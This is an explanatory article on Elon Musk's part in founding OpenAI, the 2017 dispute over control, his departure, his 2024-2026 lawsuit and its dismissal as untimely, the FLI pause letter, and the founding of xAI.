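# Elon Musk's path from OpenAI to xAI, and the TruthGPT idea

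## Why Musk helped to found OpenAI

Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, helped to found OpenAI, the artificial intelligence laboratory that later made ChatGPT, in December 2015. He left its board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. In April 2023 he named xAI's planned product TruthGPT and argued that an AI that sought the truth about the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's early years comes from the litigation that Musk began against it in 2024. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he lost in May 2026 because a jury found that he had sued too late.

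Musk's main partner in the founding was Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches start-ups. Other founders included Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, who left a research job at Google to become OpenAI's chief scientist. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, and hoped to do so before DeepMind, the laboratory Google bought in 2014 (now Google DeepMind). They also wanted their AGI to be safe, which depends in part on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

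OpenAI's legal form later caused as much trouble as its technology. It began as a nonprofit, which has no owners to whom it may pay profits. Musk first set up xAI as a public benefit corporation, which may pay profits to its owners but is committed by its charter to a stated public purpose. In Nevada, where Musk registered xAI, such a company must also report on its social impact every year, as he and xAI noted in their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025).

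### The argument with Larry Page

Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because of an insult from Larry Page, the Google co-founder and then a close friend. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and arrived at "an open-source non-profit".

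Musk's accounts of the quarrel give different dates. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he testified it took place at a meeting in 2015. In his first *Complaint* (2024), Musk had dated it to 2013 and said Page argued that the replacement of humans by machines would merely be the next stage of evolution. They may have had the argument more than once, since Musk says he often raised the subject with Page. A quarrel in 2013 would explain Musk's attempt to keep Google from acquiring DeepMind, while one in 2015 would explain the founding of OpenAI. Both versions come from Musk, who gave them about a decade later in a lawsuit where the story helped him.

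Musk's *Complaint* is also the main source for the rest of the prehistory. In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, who impressed on him how dangerous advanced AI could be. When Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he and the PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. They also spent an hour on a call trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale, but failed. Musk then hosted dinners to discuss how to counter Google, and unsuccessfully lobbied President Obama for AI regulation. He also joined an ethics board that Google had promised for DeepMind, but decided after its first meeting that the board was a façade.

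Musk's fear of DeepMind is much better documented than his quarrel with Page, because he wrote about it at the time. In a November 2015 email to Altman, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he proposed calling the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it probably had a more than 10 percent chance of creating what he called a deep mind within two or three years.

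Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reported that the two sides' lawyers disputed how much AI safety had really mattered to him. The private emails are evidence in Musk's favour. In that same November message, he told Altman that if he believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief", even if that took time away from Tesla and SpaceX. He wrote this in 2015, when he had no lawsuit to win. But the emails also repeatedly express a wish to beat a particular competitor, and it is hard to tell where the safety concern stops and the rivalry starts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, which could have worried him for either reason.

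### The emails of 2015

Altman made the first written proposal, in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public by the court case and OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". The plan depended on Altman's reasoning that they should build AI because nobody could stop it, which Musk's reply did not question.

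Altman followed up on 24 June with a plan. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get a salary plus shares in YC, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. What to publish and what to hold back would be a continuing discussion. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

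Musk became more demanding once money came up. In October, according to The Verge, Altman suggested that Musk start with a $100 million commitment. Altman also proposed a Safety Board, starting with the two of them, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that turned out to be heading in the wrong direction.

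On 20 November Altman described the plan as a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Musk objected that this sounded like a YC subsidiary. He also disliked paying people in YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary, because he thought it made their incentives less clear. He wrote: "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

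OpenAI (2024) put that sentence near the top of a December blog post arguing that Musk had questioned the nonprofit form from the start. He did question it, but he seems to have dropped the idea within days. In another November email, which The Verge lists without a day, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" that would put any surplus into its reserves. Section 501(c)(3) is the part of the tax code that covers American charities. This email was probably the later of the two, because Musk opened it by mentioning a great call with Brockman, and Brockman wrote on 22 November that he had just spoken to Musk.

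Musk appears to have treated OpenAI's nonprofit form as a means of catching Google rather than as a matter of principle. By December 2016 he was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit form "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because DeepMind was moving fast and OpenAI lacked urgency. His attitude is relevant to the 2017 talks about a for-profit.

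OpenAI's founders filed its charter on 8 December 2015 and announced the laboratory three days later, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. According to Musk's *Complaint*, he had drafted much of the opening statement, and he called Sutskever on the day of the announcement to persuade him to leave Google.

### The billion-dollar pledge

Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. When Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 22 November, Musk told him that they needed a much bigger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and that they should announce a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI then announced that its donors had committed $1 billion.

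Only a small part of that money arrived. OpenAI (2025) said in a court motion that charitable contributions from all donors, including Musk, totaled about $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020. Estimates of Musk's share range from $38 million to $45 million, and the people quoting them don't always count the same thing.

The largest documented figure for Musk's contributions is the total his lawyers gave in the *Complaint*, more than $44 million by September 2020. It includes over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, and about $3.5 million in each of the next two years. They listed the rent he paid on OpenAI's office separately, and in the *Second Amended Complaint* they called the $44 million "cash alone". When OpenAI (2024) published a first set of emails that March, it reported "less than $45M" from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Its figure for Musk almost certainly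 refers to the same total.

Musk testified that he contributed $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. It is unclear why this is about $6 million less than the $44 million figure, but rent is a reasonable guess. *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), a report from the courtroom, cites a deposition that dates his last $5 million quarterly gift to May 2017 and the end of his rent payments to 2020. *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* reports his testimony that the rent was $3 million a year. That is close to the yearly sums his lawyers counted for 2018 and 2019, so the $44 million may include rent that the $38 million leaves out, although his lawyers' phrase "cash alone" suggests otherwise.

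The Republic gives another figure, $40 million plus four Tesla cars, with most of the money passing through donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts whose donors get an immediate tax deduction but give up legal control of the money and can only recommend where it goes. OpenAI argued that the funds and YC were the real donors, so Musk had given it no cash. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not accept that Musk lost the right to sue by using an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

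By any of these counts, Musk gave about 4 percent of the billion, and roughly 30 percent of what the nonprofit raised from donors in those years. In a 2023 post, he wrongly claimed to have donated about $100 million. At trial, he argued that he stopped giving because he lost faith in OpenAI's leaders, and that his reputation and contacts also had value. The second point is fair, since a new laboratory trying to hire people away from Google needed a famous backer. But it does not mean that his $38 million fulfilled a promise to cover whatever other donors did not.

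### Safety by spreading power

The founders thought another AGI laboratory would make the world safer by helping to distribute AI's power. In his June email, Altman called a future in which AI empowers individuals the "distributed version" and said it "seems the safest". In his draft of the announcement, Musk wrote of spreading AI as widely as possible, as an extension of individual human wills, so that its power would not become too concentrated. In March 2016, in answers for a Wired article that he cleared with Musk, Brockman argued that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

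This balance-of-power argument has some force against the danger of one company or person holding an AGI that nobody else can resist. But it works only if the many agents stay roughly equal in power and defence is about as easy as attack. If a thousand people could each make a plague, their equal power would not stop one of them from releasing it. The argument also assumes alignment, because an AI can extend its owner's will only if it does what the owner wants. Distributing copies of a system that nobody can control would spread the problem.

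The founders partly recognized this. Altman's second key and the clause he wanted in the bylaws, requiring the board's consent before the release of anything that might endanger humanity, both assume that some things should not be released. So does the charter, under which OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "when applicable" gave OpenAI wide discretion over what to release. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the sentence, replacing the promise to open source the technology with one to distribute it.

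### "Yup"

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the published email put the objection to Musk directly. The sender had seen Musk and Altman praising open source in interviews, and warned that it was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world. The email linked to a Slate Star Codex blog post titled "Should AI Be Open?" Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

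Sutskever replied within the hour and summarized the argument fairly. It assumes a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time, and it assumes that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If both are true, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one first. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped recruitment.

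Five minutes later Musk answered: "Yup".

The word matters because secrecy became one of Musk's main charges against OpenAI. In the *Complaint*, he objected that OpenAI had kept the design of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, a complete secret, and said that the founders had agreed on open source. OpenAI replied by publishing the January exchange as proof that Musk had understood the mission did not require giving AGI away. Its blog post cut off Sutskever's sentence just before the remark about recruitment, which is awkward for OpenAI because it makes the early openness look like a hiring tactic.

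Musk's one-word reply shows that he accepted secrecy in principle, so he cannot easily argue that closing the research was in itself a betrayal. But it does not show that he accepted secrecy whatever the reason. The exchange was about the danger of a reckless developer, whereas Musk's case was that OpenAI hid GPT-4 mainly to make money. His *Complaint* even allows an exception to open source for safety, which is broadly consistent with the exchange.

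At the trial, Musk said that he had come up with the name "OpenAI" and that it "means open source". But in January 2016 Sutskever had given him a different definition, and Musk had agreed to it.

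## The 2017 dispute over control and Musk's departure

By mid-2017, OpenAI's founders no longer believed donations could pay for the computers they needed. Sutskever explained why in updates to Musk, collected in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In June he wrote that, until recently, a large cluster had let Google run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and he thought the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger.

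His email of 12 July estimated the costs. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying them would cost up to $12 million and running them another $5 million to $6 million over the next year, together nearly as much as Musk gave in 2017. Staff had to grow from 55 to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially every year, though Sutskever believed that less than $10 billion would be enough to build AGI. Ten billion dollars was about 75 times what the nonprofit raised from all donors between 2016 and 2020. He also thought that, with the right algorithm, there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years. This helps explain why the founders argued so hard about who would own the company.

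Musk had first questioned the nonprofit form in November 2015 and needed little persuading. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman noted Musk's view that a nonprofit had definitely been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions as "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit doing both research and hardware in 2018, and eventually a government project. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the computer game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time to "make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event".

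### The terms Musk wanted

Musk negotiated partly through Shivon Zilis, his liaison with OpenAI. On 28 August she sent him notes of a long conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. They insisted only on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with a guarantee that power over the company would be spread out after the first two or three years. Beyond that, Zilis thought they would accept near full control for Musk if he put in five to ten hours a week, and would accept stakes for themselves only slightly above a tenth of his. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

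The talks went on anyway. In messages of 4 September, Zilis and Brockman discussed a proposal under which Musk would always have three board seats or 25 percent of them, whichever was more. One of them said he had also sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 percent of the equity. OpenAI attributes this remark to Zilis and the email compilation to Brockman, so either way it is a second-hand report. The messages place Musk's demand for majority control in September 2017, although some later accounts date it to early 2018.

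Musk also wanted to be chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever recalled him saying that he hated being CEO but that everyone had to know he was in charge. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk wanted full control because not having it had hurt him in the past, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. These explanations come from his opponents in a lawsuit, but the demands themselves appear in correspondence from the time.

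### Four seats out of sixteen

Musk described the board he wanted in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. The ordinary shareholders would elect Sutskever, Brockman and Altman to three seats. The first round of investors, in which Musk would have a supermajority, would appoint "four (not three)" directors. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as allies and independent directors joined. He was aiming for 12 directors, or probably 16 if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world.

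Four of seven seats would have given Musk a 57 percent majority. An eighth director would have reduced his share to half, and a ninth would have put him in the minority. On a board of 12 he would have had a third of the votes, and on a board of 16 a quarter, which he called his "min comfort level". The fourth seat he asked for mattered at the start because three against three would have been a tie.

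Two days later Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him, and they feared he would keep it once the company was close to AGI. They added that OpenAI existed partly because the founders feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, so it made little sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

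They were nearly as hard on Altman in the email. They could not see why the CEO title meant so much to him, complained that his stated reasons kept changing, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had not pressed the issue of control because they were thinking about their own equity.

The promised dilution would mostly have met their objection once the board had all sixteen directors. Twelve directors could then outvote Musk's four, and he accepted that if everyone else they had invited was against them, "we should probably lose". But under his plan, a new director needed the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, for as long as he liked. His email also set no deadline, although Brockman and Sutskever had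 asked for one in August.

In Musk's favour, the three founders could have used the same veto. Removing a director also required all but one of the others to agree, so he could not easily have shrunk a full board back to one he controlled. He may have been sincere about stepping back, but the plan depended on his not changing his mind, and his co-founders worried that he would.

Musk replied nine minutes after the email arrived. He wrote that he had had enough and that they should either "do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would not fund OpenAI again until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. His quarterly gifts had already stopped. Within the hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which he was no longer offering.

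Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue as a nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee they would not leave to do something else. She passed on Altman's estimate that donations could reach the tens of millions, with perhaps $100 million from one donor if OpenAI gave up the for-profit, but nobody had found the $10 billion.

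### The Tesla proposal

The founders next considered an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. According to OpenAI, this would have raised $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and Musk agreed to it in mid-January 2018. By 31 January he had turned against it, telling the others that OpenAI would lose its credibility. He also wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that the only ways he could think of to avoid this were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or of both.

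Musk asked Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher he had recruited from OpenAI to Tesla, what he thought. That night, Karpathy replied that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and might by then be half a billion a year. Google's parent company earned about $20 billion a year and could easily afford that. Karpathy thought progress came mainly from computing power and data, because anyone could copy a published algorithm almost at once. He argued that if OpenAI published its research but could not match Google's scale, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free".

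He considered a for-profit OpenAI but did not favor it, because building a product from scratch would take a long time and distract from research, and investors might push the company in the wrong direction. He preferred that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Tesla already had the cars, the onboard computers and the supply chain. OpenAI's researchers could help it achieve full self-driving in about two or three years, and the profits from selling those cars would pay for AGI.

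Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman on 1 February, writing, "Andrej is exactly right." He called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", but thought that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small. According to OpenAI, he proposed an immediate budget of $1 billion, rising exponentially.

Karpathy was right that AGI research would need far more money than charity could supply, but wrong that only a company like Tesla could supply it. Tesla did not have a fully self-driving car two or three years later. Merging OpenAI into Tesla would also have put OpenAI's research under Tesla's duty to maximize returns to its shareholders, a duty Brockman and Sutskever had pointed out in September, when the founders were considering buying the chip company Cerebras through Tesla. The merger proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk's main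 concern was keeping OpenAI a charity, although he could fairly say that he was proposing it openly.

### Resignation and the capped-profit company

On 20 February 2018 Musk held a goodbye meeting with OpenAI's staff. The public explanation for his departure was a potential conflict of interest with Tesla's growing AI work. He did tell staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, but the explanation left out the argument about control. He had still not formally resigned by 25 March, when Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and should send Altman a short resignation, effective from 20 February.

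In the same note, Zilis told Musk how OpenAI now hoped to raise money. Altman was working on a deal in which four or five large companies would invest and receive at most 50 times their investment if OpenAI made a profitable AGI. In April Zilis wrote again to confirm that the investors would get equity with a capped return, issued through an unusual subsidiary.

Altman sent Musk the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, on 2 April. In it, OpenAI committed to using AGI for the benefit of all, and promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. OpenAI also said it expected to need substantial resources and to publish less of its research in future. It did not promise to remain a nonprofit. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within an hour.

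Musk still expected OpenAI to fail. On 26 December 2018 he wrote that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared it to Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, but added that he really hoped he was wrong. It was a bad forecast, but it applied only if OpenAI did not change dramatically, and its leaders were already trying to make that change.

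On 6 March 2019 Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, and asked whether he had anything to add or edit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board would control the company, and only a minority of directors could own a stake in it. Altman also said he was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment and would like Musk's advice. Musk's only recorded response came five days later, once the news was public, when he asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm".

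That request shows that he knew about the for-profit and did not object to it in writing, but not that he approved. Zilis recalled in 2022 that OpenAI had offered him equity and he had declined. He may have disapproved, been indifferent or wanted to avoid a conflict with Tesla.

### What each side told the court

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and took the dispute to federal court that August. According to OPB, he accused Altman and Brockman of shifting OpenAI into a moneymaking mode behind his back. He told the jury in April 2026 that they had duped him. PBS (2026) reported that the other founders said he had known of the plans all along.

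The most damaging evidence against OpenAI came from Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained before trial. They quoted his entry for 6 November 2017, in which he wrote after talking with Sutskever that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" (the founders' term for a public benefit corporation). Brockman also wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Further on, he thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

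OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages from Brockman's journal. According to OpenAI, Musk had asked in October for two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time, and an agreement not to poach staff. They never accepted, so on this account the line about a lie explains why Brockman refused to give an assurance he might break. He also listed a nonprofit with plenty of funding as their second choice, and wrote that they preferred a nonprofit to Tesla and that Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to kick Musk out.

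Not all of the longer passages help OpenAI. Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman's prediction that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting the for-profit, but left out the words that followed, "just without him". Those words support OpenAI's point that Musk had wanted a for-profit too, but they also make clear what Brockman felt guilty about hiding. In the same entry, Brockman wrote "the true answer is that we want him out". On 31 January 2018, replying to Musk's warning about certain failure, he listed "Try our best to remain a non-profit" among the things OpenAI had to do. He mentioned in the same email that investors were much keener than donors and that Altman was designing a new way to raise funds, so Musk had some warning.

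Musk's lawyers also selectively quoted him as insisting in September 2017 that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The call notes show that he was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to one structured as a "B-corp or C-corp or something". He did say that the nonprofit should still exist in some form, and he agreed when Sutskever suggested binding the new company to its mission.

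The documents suggest that Brockman and Sutskever were less than candid with Musk for a few months from autumn 2017, while they worked out whether they could have a for-profit without him. They do not support the broader claim that Musk believed in a permanent nonprofit while his partners secretly did not. OpenAI's defence also goes too far, because Musk's willingness to accept a for-profit he controlled does not mean he agreed to one run by Altman and backed by Microsoft, and a donor's mixed motives do not determine what a charity may do with his money.

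### The verdict and the appeal

The trial tested much less of this than it might have. Musk originally brought 26 claims, and OpenAI (2026) noted in an April filing that four were left against it: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Days before jury selection, he dropped both fraud claims to "streamline" the case, Fortune (2026) reported. Those were the claims that the journal entries about lying most directly supported. He still argued that OpenAI had misused gifts made for a charitable purpose and that the defendants had unfairly profited from them. He sought up to $134 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

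OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, attacked Musk's motive for suing, telling the jury that it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor" (Time, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial, nine jurors took under two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the legal deadline. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims. The jurors answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its obligations as a charity.

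The Ringer (2026) gives the time limits for Musk's claims as two and three years. He sued in 2024, so even the longer limit reaches back only to 2021. The American Bazaar reported that the jurors found any harm to Musk had occurred too early for his claims to be in time. The emails he received are consistent with that finding. Zilis told him about capped returns in March 2018, and Altman sent him the full plan a year later. Musk could argue that the real breach came afterwards, because a capped company under a nonprofit's control was not yet the business OpenAI became, but the jury evidently did not accept this.

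In a post quoted by the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She had said that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, and Fortune (2026) reported that she suggested an appeal might be an uphill battle. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the question of when Musk knew enough to sue is largely factual.

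His lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May, according to Swift (2026) in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. It is unclear whether they have since filed it, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on it.

Part of the original lawsuit is still pending in the lower court. In April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers put on hold Musk's antitrust claims, which concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that he won an order in July 2026 that could lead her to consider them. Swift and Wilts doubted that the claims would get far because she had already expressed scepticism about them.

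## From critic of OpenAI to founder of xAI

Musk was polite about OpenAI at first. In 2019 he explained on Twitter that Tesla had been competing with it for some of the same people and that he had disagreed with some of what its team wanted to do. He wrote that it was "just better to part ways on good terms", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Over the next four years he came to accuse OpenAI of secrecy, chasing profit, depending on Microsoft and building political bias into ChatGPT. He often combined these complaints, but they began at different times and some are much stronger than others.

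### Four complaints

Musk first criticized OpenAI for its secrecy, writing in 2020 that "OpenAI should be more open" and that he had "no control & only very limited insight" into it. He had agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, so he needed to explain what was wrong with this particular secrecy.

On 22 September 2020 OpenAI announced that it had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. Two days later Musk posted that this seemed like the opposite of open, and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports his testimony that he meant it at the time, but that Altman later assured him OpenAI was still following its mission and free to release its technology to the public. The complaint about Microsoft seems the strongest of Musk's four, because the founders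 had set up OpenAI to stop one company from holding the most powerful AI, although his own 2018 proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla weakens it.

Musk's complaint about profit came late. He had not objected in writing to the capped-profit company in 2019, but on 23 October 2022 he texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion. He wrote that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding" and added, "This is a bait and switch". The exchange is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

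Start-ups sell shares to investors in successive rounds called seed, A and B. Musk had made donations, and Altman told Zilis he did not know what the A and B rounds were. She could not tell what the problem was either. Perhaps Musk minded having no stock, or that the company still used the name he had funded, or just disliked its direction.

Altman replied that he agreed "this feels bad". He wrote that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up the capped-profit company and would still be happy to give it to him. He said OpenAI had seen no alternative, given how much capital it needed. He also said that he had no equity himself and that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it. Musk answered that he would be in San Francisco that week for the Twitter acquisition and suggested they talk.

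An offer of shares would address the complaint of an investor who feels left out, but not that of a donor who thinks a charity should not have shares to offer. Musk's text fits either complaint. At the trial he took the donor's side, testifying that outside investment was compatible with the charity's mission as long as returns were capped. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him, Musk said it "depends on how high the cap is" and that a "super high" cap would make OpenAI "really a for-profit at that point". But he had known since March 2019 that the first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their money, and he had not called that cap too high then.

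Political bias was the last complaint to appear. In the days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Musk told Altman that it was "scary good" and complained that the news media were ignoring it because it was "not a far left cause". He then began collecting answers that he thought showed left-wing bias or censorship. By April 2023 he was accusing OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", according to Gizmodo.

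The last charge, bias, has little to do with the founding promises, because a fully open nonprofit could also have built a biased chatbot. In February 2023 Musk made the other three charges in a single post, calling OpenAI a closed-source, maximum-profit company that Microsoft effectively controlled, and saying this was not what he had intended. Those three were reasons to resent OpenAI or sue it, but his idea for a product came from the bias complaint.

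### The pause letter

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in AI, and the heads of several other nonprofits. The other signatories heard of the letter only when asked to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

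The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter's date. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, and governments were to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, and liability for harm caused by AI.

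The Institute's main reason for calling for a pause was that laboratories were in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It quoted OpenAI's own remark that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." It also wrote that decisions of this size "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", although Musk, who signed the letter, was himself an unelected tech leader.

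More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March (Fortune, 2023), and 27,565 had signed by 5 May. Margaret Mitchell, whose research the Institute had cited, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Institute answered that the computation used in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold.

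Musk's funding of the Institute was one reason for suspicion. In January 2015 he gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described the Institute as "funded and advised by Elon Musk". Reuters first called the Musk Foundation the Institute's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a large unconditional gift in 2021, as the Institute's largest donor by far. It adds that donors do not influence the Institute's positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Nobody seems to have produced evidence that he did,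 and the Institute had worried about advanced AI since its founding in 2014.

### Did he want time to catch up?

The more serious suspicion concerns what Musk was doing that month.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk forms X.AI Corp. in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter, which is public by 29 March |
| April | Press reports describe Musk recruiting AI researchers and buying thousands of GPUs |
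| 17 April | Fox News airs the interview in which he announces TruthGPT |
| 12 July | Musk launches xAI publicly |
| 4 November | xAI unveils Grok, its chatbot |

Musk formed xAI thirteen days before the date on the letter. The Nevada filing lists him as director and Jared Birchall, who had registered the abandoned for-profit in 2017, as secretary. The letter lists Musk as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter" and does not mention xAI. Running an AI company did not disqualify signatories. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture both signed as heads of theirs, so readers could see what they stood to gain and discount their views accordingly. Readers could not do this with Musk because his connection to xAI was not disclosed.

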